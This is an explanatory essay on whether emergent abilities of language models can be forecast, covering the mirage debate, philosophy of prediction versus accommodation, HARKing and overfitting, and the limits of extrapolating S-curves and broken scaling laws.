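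Still, a task can have more than one natural measure. An analyst could reasonably score an addition problem by the number of correct digits, the number of edits, the distance from the right number, or the probability of the right answer. If the analyst searches BIG-bench's long list of measures after a jump and reports whichever one is smooth, the result is weaker evidence than if the analyst had named the measure beforehand, even though every measure on the list is sensible.

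Another difficulty with multi-step tasks is knowing which one to measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that one of the best ways to find new abilities is to release a model and see what people do with it. People notice an ability when it becomes useful, and usefulness depends on getting whole answers right. They then look for a linear measure, which gives credit in proportion to the correct parts, for a task that all-or-nothing scoring has already brought to their attention. The paper therefore warns that a focus on linear measures "may be hindsight bias". Even if everyone had agreed years ago to give partial credit, nobody would have tracked it for an ability that nobody had thought of.

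Barnett's answer, in the post that opened the discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues, was to build many benchmarks in advance and measure how scores change with scale. People worried about hacking, for example, can write a test for it now. A sceptic in the thread replied that in the attempts they had seen, either the scores didn't change smoothly or they stopped tracking performance on the real task at an unexpected time. The sceptic's examples included ratings for Go programs, arithmetic in language models, and AlphaFold, the DeepMind system for predicting protein structures, which seemed to have had almost no precursor. The sceptic also admitted that nobody seemed to have tried very hard, so the examples are decent evidence that the approach hadn't worked as of 2023 but weak evidence that it can't work at all.

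### Making a jump out of a line

Redrawing also works in the other direction. A commenter on LessWrong observed that if bending an axis is enough to make a jump disappear, then somebody else can bend a straight line into a jump and call it emergent. *From Approximation to Emergence* has a compact example. Let a hidden score grow with scale $s$ as

$$z_s = a\log s + b,$$

and count the model as successful when $z_s$ exceeds a cut-off $\tau$. Success goes from 0 to 1 at a single scale, and the hidden score has no break anywhere. Schaeffer's team did much the same with real image models.

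The example shows that a sharp jump can be predictable, though it can also be read as favouring neither side, since each can get the picture it wants. Suppose the hidden score is 40 at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and 50 at $10^{23}$, gaining 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and the cut-off is 65. The jump will come at $10^{24.5}$ FLOPs, or about $3\cdot10^{24}$. A forecaster who knows the hidden score and the cut-off can work this out while every existing model still fails.

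The inverse-function argument does not apply to that forecaster, who never used the pass-or-fail curve. The forecast relies on the hidden score, which is an assumption of the example. For a real task, researchers would have to find such a score, check that its growth follows a straight line, and learn where the cut-off lies. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the evidence that researchers can design such progress measures "anecdotal" and warns that a measure can be easy to predict without tracking the ability in question.

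### What has anyone predicted since?

The defender on LessWrong proposed a test. If researchers keep using the same two measures, token edit distance and the Brier score, they should continue to see progress without sudden breaks on most benchmarks. That result would at least partly refute the charge of fitting curves after the fact. The test is fair because it fixes the measures in advance and relies on new data. But it is rather loose, because it sets no date, doesn't define a break, and the word "most" allows many exceptions.

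The results so far are mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tracked models' scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and C-Eval, as the models trained. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer all stayed flat until the loss on general text fell below a certain level, which was similar for all three, and then improved. Two tests can't refute a claim about most benchmarks, but both are well known, and the Brier score is one of the defender's own measures. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, also found that switching to the Brier score isn't enough to make multiple-choice results predictable. Their group includes all three people who wrote the mirage paper.

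More favourable evidence comes from *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), which tested 19 models on a new benchmark. Overall scores stayed near zero up to a reported training compute of $2\cdot10^{25}$ FLOPs, then rose sharply. The researchers scored each intermediate step separately, fitted a regression to the smaller models, and used it to predict the step scores of the five best models. They noted that the last step in one part of the test is simple division, which people don't usually consider an emergent ability, and concluded that errors accumulating across steps may explain the jump.

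The 2023 account also held on a new test in another language, which gives it some support. The result is less useful as a check on the defender's prediction, because the researchers measured accuracy per step, not edit distance or the Brier score, and they chose that measure to explain a jump they had already seen. They also already had the five best models' results when they predicted them.

About two and a half years after Schaeffer and colleagues' mirage paper, a critic in the thread discussing it returned to the defender's claim that the measures weren't ad hoc and asked what they had successfully predicted since then. No reply in the thread names a crossing point that anyone had stated in advance.

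A defender has one decent answer to this, which another participant gave in the 2021 argument. A lack of successful predictions counts against a theory only if the people who hold it were trying to make some. Schaeffer's team were trying to explain published jumps and never claimed to predict when future ones would happen. They therefore didn't fail at forecasting, but nobody can cite their paper as an example of successful forecasting either.

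The record elsewhere was also thin. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reviews work on early-warning signs, including extrapolation from smaller models to larger ones, and finds no earlier study that scored a forecast properly. The paper's standard for proper scoring is to state in advance when an ability will arrive, give an honest range of uncertainty, and count false alarms on models that never acquire it. This finding favours the paper's own method, which is supposed to fill the gap, but it agrees with the critic on LessWrong, who had also found no such forecast.

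### Three claims under one word

People on both sides use "predictable" for at least three different claims.

- **The curve is smooth.** Under some measure, performance changes gradually with scale.
- **The crossing point is predictable in principle.** The smaller models' results contain enough information to locate it, given a rule that somebody could have fixed beforehand.
- **Somebody can state the crossing point now.** They have the rule, they have applied it, and they can name a scale.

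The mirage paper mostly provides evidence that performance improves smoothly with scale. Koyejo's remark in Quanta sounds like a claim about what is predictable in principle. Barnett hopes to forecast dangerous abilities, which would require someone to say in advance at what scale they will appear, and Li denies that anyone can do that yet. She and Koyejo could both be right, since an ability could be predictable in principle before anyone knows how to predict it.

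A commenter on LessWrong compared two warnings about language models. The first is that they will suddenly become competent at hacking computers at $10^{28}$ FLOPs of training, and the second is that this will happen at some scale nobody can know in advance. The commenter found the second far more worrying. A developer who believes the first warning can prepare before training a model of that size. Redrawing the hacking score as a smooth curve after the jump wouldn't have helped anyone facing the second.

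The inverse-function argument shows that a curve redrawn after the jump cannot by itself support the claim that somebody can state the crossing point now. The smooth curve may still describe the data accurately, but it is little evidence of foresight, because an analyst who is free to choose the axis can always produce one. The argument does not show that crossing points are unpredictable in principle, because it covers only a transformation $g$ chosen after the jump, and $g$ can also come from the structure of the task or from another model family.

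Progress found afterwards can't easily settle whether crossing points are predictable in principle. Windows on Theory describes a case from Barak's own research in which a network learns parities, meaning whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. The network's error and loss both drop abruptly, while the weights on the relevant positions grow more gradually. But an observer has to know which positions matter to know which weights to watch, and those positions are what the network is being trained to find. A researcher who built the puzzle knows them, but a developer waiting to see whether a model will learn to do something new usually has no such knowledge.

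A smooth trend can still justify a vaguer forecast. One participant in the 2021 argument compared perplexity to the falling cost of transistors. Nobody could have used that curve to predict the transistor density at which the iPhone would appear, but people who took the curve seriously were right to expect computing to keep changing what was possible. Similarly, a steadily falling loss is a reason to expect further abilities, though it can't be used to predict which ones or when. That may be enough for deciding whether to invest in larger models, but not for deciding whether the next one needs stronger safeguards before training begins.

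Critics who say that jumps are unpredictable are also making a claim about the future. In the 2021 argument, one of them said that important milestones are hard to define in advance and much easier to recognize in hindsight. A defender of smooth trends responded with a challenge to precisely define a measurable jump that the trends don't lead one to expect, and bet on it. The critic is probably right about milestones, but this also weakens the critics' case, because nobody can show that a forecast of a milestone failed if the milestone couldn't be defined beforehand.

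## When a choice made after the data can still count as prediction

Philosophers of science have long debated whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from being built to fit it, which they call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses the name predictivism for the view that prediction gives more support. The LessWrong critics of redrawn curves in effect took this view of measures. But predictivists disagree about why prediction gives more support, and the reason determines how much weight to give a threshold that an analyst picks after a jump.

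### Does the date matter?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress the ignorant, and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should care about them. John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921. "The peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary," he wrote, but he also explained why it seems real. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, while people who propose one afterwards may have only its fit to the data. The earlier hypothesis is usually better supported because of that extra reason, so a guess made without one gains nothing from coming first.

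On this logical view, support depends on the hypothesis, the evidence and what people already know, not on whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first. The philosopher Colin Howson used an example to argue against the opposite extreme, the claim that facts used in building a theory can never support it. Somebody draws a ticket from an urn 1,000 times, putting it back each time, finds that 30 percent of the draws are black, and proposes that about 30 percent of the tickets in the urn are black. The proposal is very likely to be right to within three percentage points, although it comes entirely from the draws.

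A crossing point can have the same kind of support. OpenAI's scores are good evidence that the GPT-3 family reaches 50 percent on three-digit addition somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, even if nobody predicted it. But Howson's example works because we already know how the tickets are drawn, and only one number is missing. We have no comparable knowledge of how one model family's crossing point relates to another's, so the same scores give little support to the claim that the next family will cross in the same place. That claim needs a reason apart from the jump.

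The best-known example on the other side comes from the philosopher Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), which lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper among those who thought that a fact supports a theory less if it was already known when the theory was proposed. In Maher's thought experiment, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the irregular sequence of results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person more about the hundredth toss.

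Maher's explanation is that the second person probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in $2^{99}$, or about one in $6\cdot10^{29}$, so even a far-fetched method is more believable than luck. The first person's list is not evidence of a method.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. It then hardly matters whether someone predicted the tosses or watched them first, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. Lange concluded that whether a hypothesis came before or after the facts matters less than whether some of those facts support the rest.

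A forecaster who correctly named the crossing points of several families in advance would therefore deserve some trust about the next one, even if they refused to explain how they did it. Reading crossing points off finished curves does not yet show that a forecaster has a method.

### Facts that went into the theory

Relying on dates to decide what counts as a prediction also gives the wrong result in a famous case. Astronomers knew about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein developed general relativity, which accounts for it. Einstein seemingly didn't use the shift to build the theory, so people often count it as a prediction, as Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*. This is why most philosophers now ask whether the theorist used a fact, instead of whether the theorist could have known it. A fact is use-novel for a theory if it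 played no part in building that theory.

Critics object that use-novelty makes evidence depend on a theorist's thoughts. The philosopher John Worrall answers by asking whether anyone needed the fact to build the theory. He divides a theory into a core and free parameters, which are numbers the core leaves open. For example, the core of the wave theory of light doesn't include the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. Those bands support the completed theory only if there is already good reason to accept the core. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. If the completed theory then correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, such as one with a single slit, the new result supports the core as well. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall (2014) argues that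 Maher's coin example, properly understood, doesn't show that time order matters in any scientifically significant way.

Worrall's distinction also applies to the mirage paper's formula for exact match. For answers of a known length, the formula's core has two free parameters, and two scores are enough to set them. Using the addition scores of the second- and third-largest GPT-3 models, the formula forecasts the largest model's score to within two points. The forecast doesn't use the largest model's own score, so on Worrall's account it is a prediction, even if someone calculates it years later.

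But the choice of models also works like a free parameter, since another defensible pair gave a forecast that was far too low. Anyone who chose the two models just below the largest because that pair gave the better forecast has used the largest model's score, even though it isn't in the calculation.

A pass mark or measure that an analyst picks to put the crossing point at the jump can also support a forecast, if there is independent reason to think that other model families cross at the same scale on that measure. The jump then shows what that scale is, but it can't show that other families share it.

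### Overfitting and sixty ways to describe a jump

A third group of philosophers think the date matters only as a sign of some other problem. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Any set of scores contains noise as well as a trend. An overfitted curve fits the noise too, which brings it closer to the old data but usually makes it worse at predicting new data.

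GPT-3's addition scores provide an extreme example. A polynomial with seven coefficients passes exactly through the scores of the seven smaller models when they are plotted against the logarithm of model size, but it predicts a score of about 880 percent for the largest model. If the fourth-smallest model had answered one more of the 2,000 questions correctly, that prediction would have been about 95 percentage points lower.

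Hitchcock and Sober draw on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its fit to the old. (A model here is a type of curve with adjustable numbers.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the estimate as

$$\log \Pr(\text{Data} \mid L(M)) - k,$$

where $L(M)$ is the best-fitting curve of type $M$ and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. With natural logarithms, an extra parameter improves the estimate only if it makes the observed data more than $e$, or about 2.7, times as probable.

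Suppose Penny builds a theory from half of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we can estimate how accurately each theory will predict new data, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to prefer Penny's. But if we don't know what the theories are or how the two scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

Readers of a published threshold often see the final curve but not the ones the analyst discarded. Suppose an analyst has five measures, four pass marks for each and three curve shapes, which gives $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ possible descriptions of one jump. For each description, the analyst hides the largest model's result, fits the curve to the smaller models and checks whether it places the crossing point close to the true one. If none of the descriptions has predictive value, but each has a 5 percent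 chance of coming close by luck, three of the 60 will succeed on average. If the descriptions are also independent, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^n$, where $n$ is the number tried.

| Descriptions tried | Chance of at least one lucky success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo likewise notes in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (2014) that when researchers search through 20 factors for a correlation, at least one will look statistically significant by chance more than half the time.

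When a single description is named beforehand and would certainly succeed if it were good, its success is strong evidence, because success is 20 times as likely if the description is good as if it is worthless. With 60 descriptions, the analyst is certain to find a success if one of them is good, but will also find one 95 percent of the time if none is, so finding a success is almost no evidence that any of them is good. Even if one is good, an analyst who picks at random among the successes will pick it only about a third of the time.

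The 60 descriptions aren't fully independent, since a curve that works for a 50 percent pass mark will often work for 60 percent. If they amount to ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one lucky success drops to 40 percent, which is still far too high for one success to mean much.

Each of the 60 curves may have only two adjustable parameters, so Akaike's penalty on the published curve would be small. But *Model Selection* explains that the more hypotheses a model contains, the better it can conform to noise, and 60 simple curves behave like one very flexible model when the analyst is free to choose among them. Yarkoni (2017) recommends judging a model by its error on data that the researchers didn't use to fit it. Hiding the largest model's result doesn't provide such a test if the analyst then compares all 60 curves with it and keeps the best match, because the analyst has used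 the result to choose the curve.

An analyst who reports the search can correct for it. With 60 descriptions, the overall risk of a lucky match stays at or below 5 percent if the analyst accepts only matches that would occur by luck once in 1,200 attempts for each description. Readers need to know how many descriptions were tried to make this correction themselves.

### Could the test have failed?

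Mayo argues that data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and so good a fit would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. She calls a test that meets the second condition severe. For her, severity is the real issue, not whether the data came before the hypothesis or were used to form it. An analyst can therefore use the same data to form and support a hypothesis, provided the procedure would probably have exposed a mistake.

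One of her examples is a dent in her own car. She looked near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and police officers got its driver to back into her car again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. She had built the hypothesis from the dent, but the wrong car would have been very unlikely to match so well.

Her opposite example is Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that cataclysms had struck the ancient world. When a culture kept records but none mentioned the cataclysms, he said it had collective amnesia. He could have used this explanation for any missing record, whether or not the culture had forgotten anything.

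Both hypotheses were bound to fit the data used to build them, but only Velikovsky's would have fitted just as well if it were false. Mayo thinks that philosophers who deny that data can ever support a hypothesis built from them confuse a guaranteed fit with a fit that is guaranteed even if the hypothesis is false. Hitchcock and Sober object that her standard would also disqualify a reliable weighing, since the reported weight always fits the reading on the scale. Mayo replies that her standard concerns the chance of reporting a false weight, which is low for a good scale.

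GPT-3's crossing point on three-digit addition passes her test as a measurement. If the largest model could really answer only 30 percent of such problems, it would be very unlikely to get 80 percent of 2,000 of them right. But the jump is not a severe test of a rule for future models if an analyst found that rule by trying measures, pass marks and curves until one would have "predicted" the jump. Had the jump come one model earlier, the same search would probably have produced another rule that fitted equally well.

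Mayo's requirement is also less precise than it looks in the table of lucky successes. She admits that in many cases, even fully statistical ones, there is no general way to calculate how much a choice made after seeing the data raises the risk of error. Nobody can say exactly how many independent attempts 60 overlapping descriptions amount to, so an exact correction for a late choice is usually impossible.

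### Hypotheses that look older than they are

Psychologists call concealing this kind of search HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. His survey data suggested that at least some forms of it were common and widely seen as inappropriate. *The Costs of HARKing* compares it to a Texan who shoots at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and tells his friends he's a good shot.

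HARKing means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had been formed before. Schaeffer and colleagues said openly that they were re-examining published jumps, so applying edit distance to those jumps wasn't HARKing. It would have been if they had claimed to have expected the smooth curve before seeing any scores. Disclosure lets readers discount the evidence properly, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

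Philosophers disagree about how much harm HARKing does. Rubin (2022), a journal paper also called *The Costs of HARKing*, critically reviews 12 costs that Kerr attributed to it. *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription* describes when HARKing makes findings more reliable and when it makes them less so. This fits the logical view, which holds that a good hypothesis stays good whatever its author says about where it came from. But misreporting the origin hides how many alternatives the author tried, and readers need that number to judge how strongly a match with the data supports the hypothesis.

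Researchers usually guard against this by preregistering, which means recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. The Embassy of Good Science's *Data driven hypotheses without disclosure ('HARKing')* recommends preregistration because replication can expose HARKing only after the damage is done. Preregistration mainly shows that the researcher had one description in mind and not 60. In Hitchcock and Sober's terms, it lets readers check the part of the method that they normally can't see. It doesn't make the hypothesis itself more plausible.

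### Freezing a late choice

An analyst can still make predictions with a threshold chosen after a jump by writing down the complete rule, leaving it unchanged and applying it to results that weren't used to choose it. Each new result can then count as evidence that the rule forecasts well, although the jump that suggested the rule does not. The philosophers' different accounts all support this conclusion, because the new result is use-novel, the analyst can't have overfitted the rule to it, and the rule can fail.

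If a worthless rule has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on new data by luck, one success is fairly strong evidence, and two independent successes would happen only once in 400 attempts. The analyst's search through 60 descriptions doesn't weaken this evidence, because the search didn't use the new data.

A successful prediction supports different conclusions depending on which data are new. Testing the same models on new questions shows whether the original scores were noisy, but not whether the rule works for other models. Testing a larger model from the same family shows whether the curve continues as the analyst assumed. Using a different task shows whether the measure and pass mark work for abilities other than the one they were based on, and using a different model family shows whether the crossing point depends on details of training.

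Testing a fixed rule on later models can be a hard test. Suppose someone had used GPT-3 in 2020 to fix the rule that language models need 13 billion parameters to learn simple addition. Later models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that scored at least 98.5 percent would have been strong evidence against it. A rule based on loss or training compute might have done better. But switching to such a rule because the first one failed is another choice made after the data, so the new rule needs to be tested on more new data.

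Analysts can also cheat with a frozen rule by choosing when to stop testing it. Mayo describes researchers who keep collecting data until the result excludes zero, which is bound to happen eventually even if the true value is zero. In the same way, an analyst could test a worthless rule on one model family after another and announce the first success. If the rule has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on each family, the chance of at least one success in 20 families is about 64 percent. Readers need to know about the failures too in order to judge the rule.

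### A mechanism stated late

One objection to this caution is that some explanations aren't derived from the jump, so it seems unfair to deny them credit because they were proposed after it. For example, the rule that converts per-token accuracy into exact match gives the same result whether someone works it out in 2019 or 2023. On this view, the mirage paper shouldn't get less credit because Wei and colleagues had already published their jumps.

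Choosing the formula after the jump mostly shouldn't count against it. Keynes would say there is a reason for the formula apart from its fit to the data, and on Worrall's account it can be derived without using the jump. The formula also led to a prediction about longer answers that could have failed. Only someone who thinks the date of a choice matters in itself would deny the formula credit.

Chemists seem to have judged evidence in a similar way. In *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, Scerri and Worrall concluded that accommodations played as large a role as predictions in chemists' acceptance of Mendeleev's periodic table. A notable accommodation was argon, which had to be fitted into the table after its discovery. They found little support for the common account that chemists accepted the table because Mendeleev had used it to predict three unknown elements. The historian Stephen Brush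 disagrees and thinks the timing of the predictions did matter.

An explanation proposed after the data deserves credit only for what follows from its mechanism. It can get full credit for showing why a steady improvement can look abrupt, but none for locating the jump, which the formula can't do by itself.

It can also be hard to tell whether a mechanism is really independent of the jump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theorist who already knows a result may tailor a theory to it without realizing. More than one mechanism can usually explain a jump. Multiplying many per-token probabilities can produce one, and so can a cut-off, a test with too few questions, or a mixture of lucky and unlucky training runs. Each can be derived without reference to any particular jump, but a person who picks the one that best fits a published curve is still choosing with hindsight. Choosing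 among four mechanisms is a much smaller problem than choosing among 60 descriptions, and a person can test the chosen mechanism on a consequence nobody has looked at yet.

Late explanations have one small advantage. Dellsén points out that scientists who built a hypothesis to fit existing data are less likely to have manipulated the data to fit the hypothesis. A developer that has publicly forecast its next model's score can influence the result by adding practice problems to the training data or picking the prompt format that brings the score closest to the forecast. OpenAI had no motive to make GPT-3's addition scores fit the mirage paper's explanation, since it published them in 2020, three years before the paper.

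## Why results below the jump do not fix where it will come

Fixing a rule in advance protects a forecast from hindsight, but most rules contain numbers that the forecaster has to estimate from the smaller models. Even if everyone agrees beforehand on the task, the measure, the pass mark and the shape of the curve, the forecaster still has to fit the curve and read off where it crosses the pass mark. That answer can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because curves that cross at very different points can be nearly identical over the range of the smaller models.

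### Curves that begin alike

A common choice for a score that starts near zero and later levels off is the logistic curve, an S-curve with three adjustable numbers:

$$y = \frac{K}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}}.$$

Here $y$ is the score and $x$ is the natural logarithm of scale. $K$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises, and $x_0$ is the midpoint, where the score reaches half the ceiling. Far below the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so

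$$y \approx Ke^{k(x-x_0)} = \left(Ke^{-kx_0}\right)e^{kx}.$$

Scores from this region determine $k$ and the product in brackets, but not $K$ and $x_0$ separately. Halving the ceiling and lowering the midpoint by $(\ln 2)/k$ gives the same early scores.

Three imaginary model families show how much this matters. All have $k = 1$, so their scores at first grow in proportion to model size.

| Model size | Ceiling 100%, midpoint at 1,000 | Ceiling 60%, midpoint at 600 | Ceiling 40%, midpoint at 400 |
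|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.99% | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 38% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 57% | 38% |

The first family crosses the 50 percent pass mark at size 1,000, the second crosses it at 3,000, and the third never does. At size 10, a forecaster who knew everything except whether the family was the first or the third would need a test of about 1.9 million questions to tell them apart by two standard errors. Even at size 100, their scores differ by only 22 answers on a 2,000-question test, and chance typically moves such a score by about 13 answers.

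An S-curve combines a force that drives growth with one that damps it as the ceiling gets closer. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data contain plenty of information about the growth but very little about the damping. In one of their examples, the damping doesn't start until the curve reaches half its ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements below that point couldn't show where the ceiling is. Three perfect measurements would determine all three parameters of a true logistic curve, but real processes needn't be logistic. They warn that choosing the logistic curve because it is easy to fit gives only "spurious certainty".

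They also ran a test in which the fitted curve had the right shape. They took five points from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random noise, and estimated the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because the team had started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so a forecaster who ignored the data would have guessed exactly 1. They also caution that a single trial is far more uncertain than the average of 500.

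Early forecasts tend to put the midpoint too soon and the ceiling too low. In the paper's simulated epidemic, logistic curves fitted as it unfolded put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the level at the time. The paper's real examples include decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 forecast that COVID-19 infections would total 14.12 million. By September 2021, the count had reached at least ten times that.

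A recent dispute about AI progress has the same structure, with release dates on the axis instead of scale. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It reported exponential growth and said that an S-curve fitted to its data would not bend until far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve with a free ceiling to 15 leading models and put the bend (the curve's midpoint) at 6 June 2025, five months before the release of the newest model in their data. A midpoint just behind the latest data is expected from the bias that Sandberg's team describe, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone can't rule out either view. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that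 anyone who predicts a plateau should either model its causes or explain why the trend shouldn't be expected to last about as long again as it already has.

### A known ceiling

Unlike the curves for oil and epidemics, the curve for benchmark accuracy has a known ceiling of 100 percent. Fixing the ceiling $K$ at 1 removes its trade-off with the midpoint. Two scores measured without error would then determine the whole logistic curve, and its midpoint would be where accuracy crosses 50 percent.

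This is a fair reply, and Sandberg and colleagues agree that an independently known ceiling helps. They think the rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a curve passes a third of its ceiling might be trustworthy in such cases, if the forecaster also knows whether the curve is symmetric. But a third of the ceiling is already well into a jump. On three-digit addition, no GPT-3 model scored between 8.4 and 80.4 percent, so a forecaster following the rule would have had to wait until the largest model had passed that point.

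Below the jump, noise can overwhelm the signal even with the ceiling fixed. Suppose a forecaster has GPT-3's addition scores only up to 6.7 billion parameters. The two largest of these models got 15 and 18 sums right out of 2,000. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 fitted to those two scores reaches 50 percent at around $10^{20}$ parameters, hundreds of millions of times the size of the largest GPT-3. If luck had changed each count by four, to 11 and 22, the forecast would have been about 2.3 trillion. If the counts had been equal, the curve would never have reached 50 percent. The true crossing point is between 13 and 175 billion. The forecast drops to 26 billion only when the 13-billion model's score is included, and by then the jump has started.

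A larger test, or finer sampling of rare successes, would reduce the noise, but how much larger the test must be depends on how often guesses succeed. On a test with four options, a model that knew 1 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would average 25.75 percent. Distinguishing it from a model that guessed everything would take about 13,000 questions. With exact match on long answers, where guesses almost never succeed, such a model would usually get at least one answer right in a few hundred questions. The ceiling may also be below 1, since some tests have mistakes in their answer keys and a model family may level off before it gets everything right.

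The forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In the token model, the score on an answer of $L$ tokens is $\exp(-L(N/c)^a)$. On a logarithmic axis this is a Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve that is steepest at a score of 37 percent, rather than at 50 percent like a logistic curve. Suppose a ten-token answer follows this curve with $a = -0.5$, and a forecaster has error-free scores of 1.1 and 4.2 percent from models of sizes $5c$ and $10c$. A logistic curve fitted through those scores, with the correct ceiling, puts the 50 percent crossing at about $50c$, but the true crossing is at $208c$.

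### Small errors in the exponent

Now give the forecaster the right formula as well. With a 50 percent pass mark on a ten-token answer, the loss per token has to fall to $(\ln 2)/10$, or about 0.069. Setting $(N/c)^a$ equal to that gives the crossing point:

$$\frac{N}{c} = \left(\frac{10}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/|a|}.$$

The forecaster has to estimate $a$ from small models, and the crossing point is very sensitive to it.

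| Exponent $a$ | Chance of a correct token at $N/c = 10$ | Exact match at $N/c = 10$ | $N/c$ at the 50% crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.73 | 4.2% | 208 |
| −0.45 | 0.70 | 2.9% | 377 |
| −0.40 | 0.67 | 1.9% | 790 |

The three families have the same loss at $N/c = 1$, and at 10 their chances of a correct token are still within six percentage points. Yet the last family to cross the threshold does so at nearly four times the model size of the first. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to model size, the last family needs about 14 times the training compute to cross. Near $a = -0.5$, a 1 percent error in the exponent moves the crossing point by about 5 percent.

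The number of tokens can also mislead. If errors cluster, so that a ten-token answer behaves like only six independent steps, the loss needs to fall only to 0.116. With $a = -0.5$, the crossing point then drops from 208 to about 75. With $a = -0.4$, it would be about 220, so someone who wrongly assumed ten independent steps and an exponent of −0.5 would predict 208, which is close to correct only because the two errors nearly cancel.

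Clustering is easier to check than the exponent. At $N/c = 10$ with $a = -0.5$, ten independent steps give an exact-match score of 4 percent and six give 15 percent, a difference large enough to detect with even a modest test. But the check applies only to the models tested, and larger models may make different kinds of mistakes. A forecaster who trusted the formula but was unsure about both the exponent and the number of independent steps would have to allow for crossing points from 75 to 790, a roughly tenfold range.

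### Bends that leave no trace

The calculation assumes that one power law holds all the way to the crossing point. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, allow for several power laws joined by bends, which they call breaks. With their floor written as $y_\infty$ and one factor $B_i$ for each break, the curve is

$$y = y_\infty + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}}\,B_1(x)\cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x) = \frac{1}{\bigl[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr]^{c_i f_i}}.$$

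In this formula, $x$ is scale, not its logarithm, and $y$ is a measure such as the error rate. The constants $b$ and $c_0$ describe the first power law. Each of the $n$ breaks has a location $d_i$, a change in slope $c_i$ and a parameter $f_i$ that sets how sharp the bend is, with smaller values making it sharper. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor. Setting $c_0 = 0$ gives a flat stretch at the start, where models perform at chance.

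Each break multiplies the curve by a factor that is close to 1 until scale approaches $d_i$. At half of $d_i$, a sharp break with $c_i = 2$ and $f_i = 0.1$ lowers the error above the floor by 0.02 percent, which no realistic test would detect. At twice $d_i$, it cuts that error to a quarter of what the old trend would give. A gentle break, with the same $c_i$ but $f_i = 1$, lowers the error by 17 percent at a tenth of $d_i$, so a careful forecaster might detect it in advance.

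Caballero and colleagues tried to extrapolate the performance of a small network learning four-digit addition as the number of training examples grew. They averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size. The curve bent at around 415 examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720. When they replaced the real results with a noise-free simulation, they still needed data up to the break at 415. They add that nobody can currently extrapolate past a further sharp break well beyond the data.

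In ordinary tests of extrapolation, their formula did better than four rival curves on 75 percent of language tasks and 69 percent of image-classification tasks. But most of those fits used results from around a break, so they mainly show that the formula can follow a bend that has already begun. With enough breaks, the formula can also fit any smooth curve. Even one break requires six constants, and GPT-3 has only eight sizes. The researchers fitted the formula to the seven smaller GPT-3 models and accurately predicted the largest model's results on some tasks, but they say seven points are too few on many others because results vary so much between training runs.

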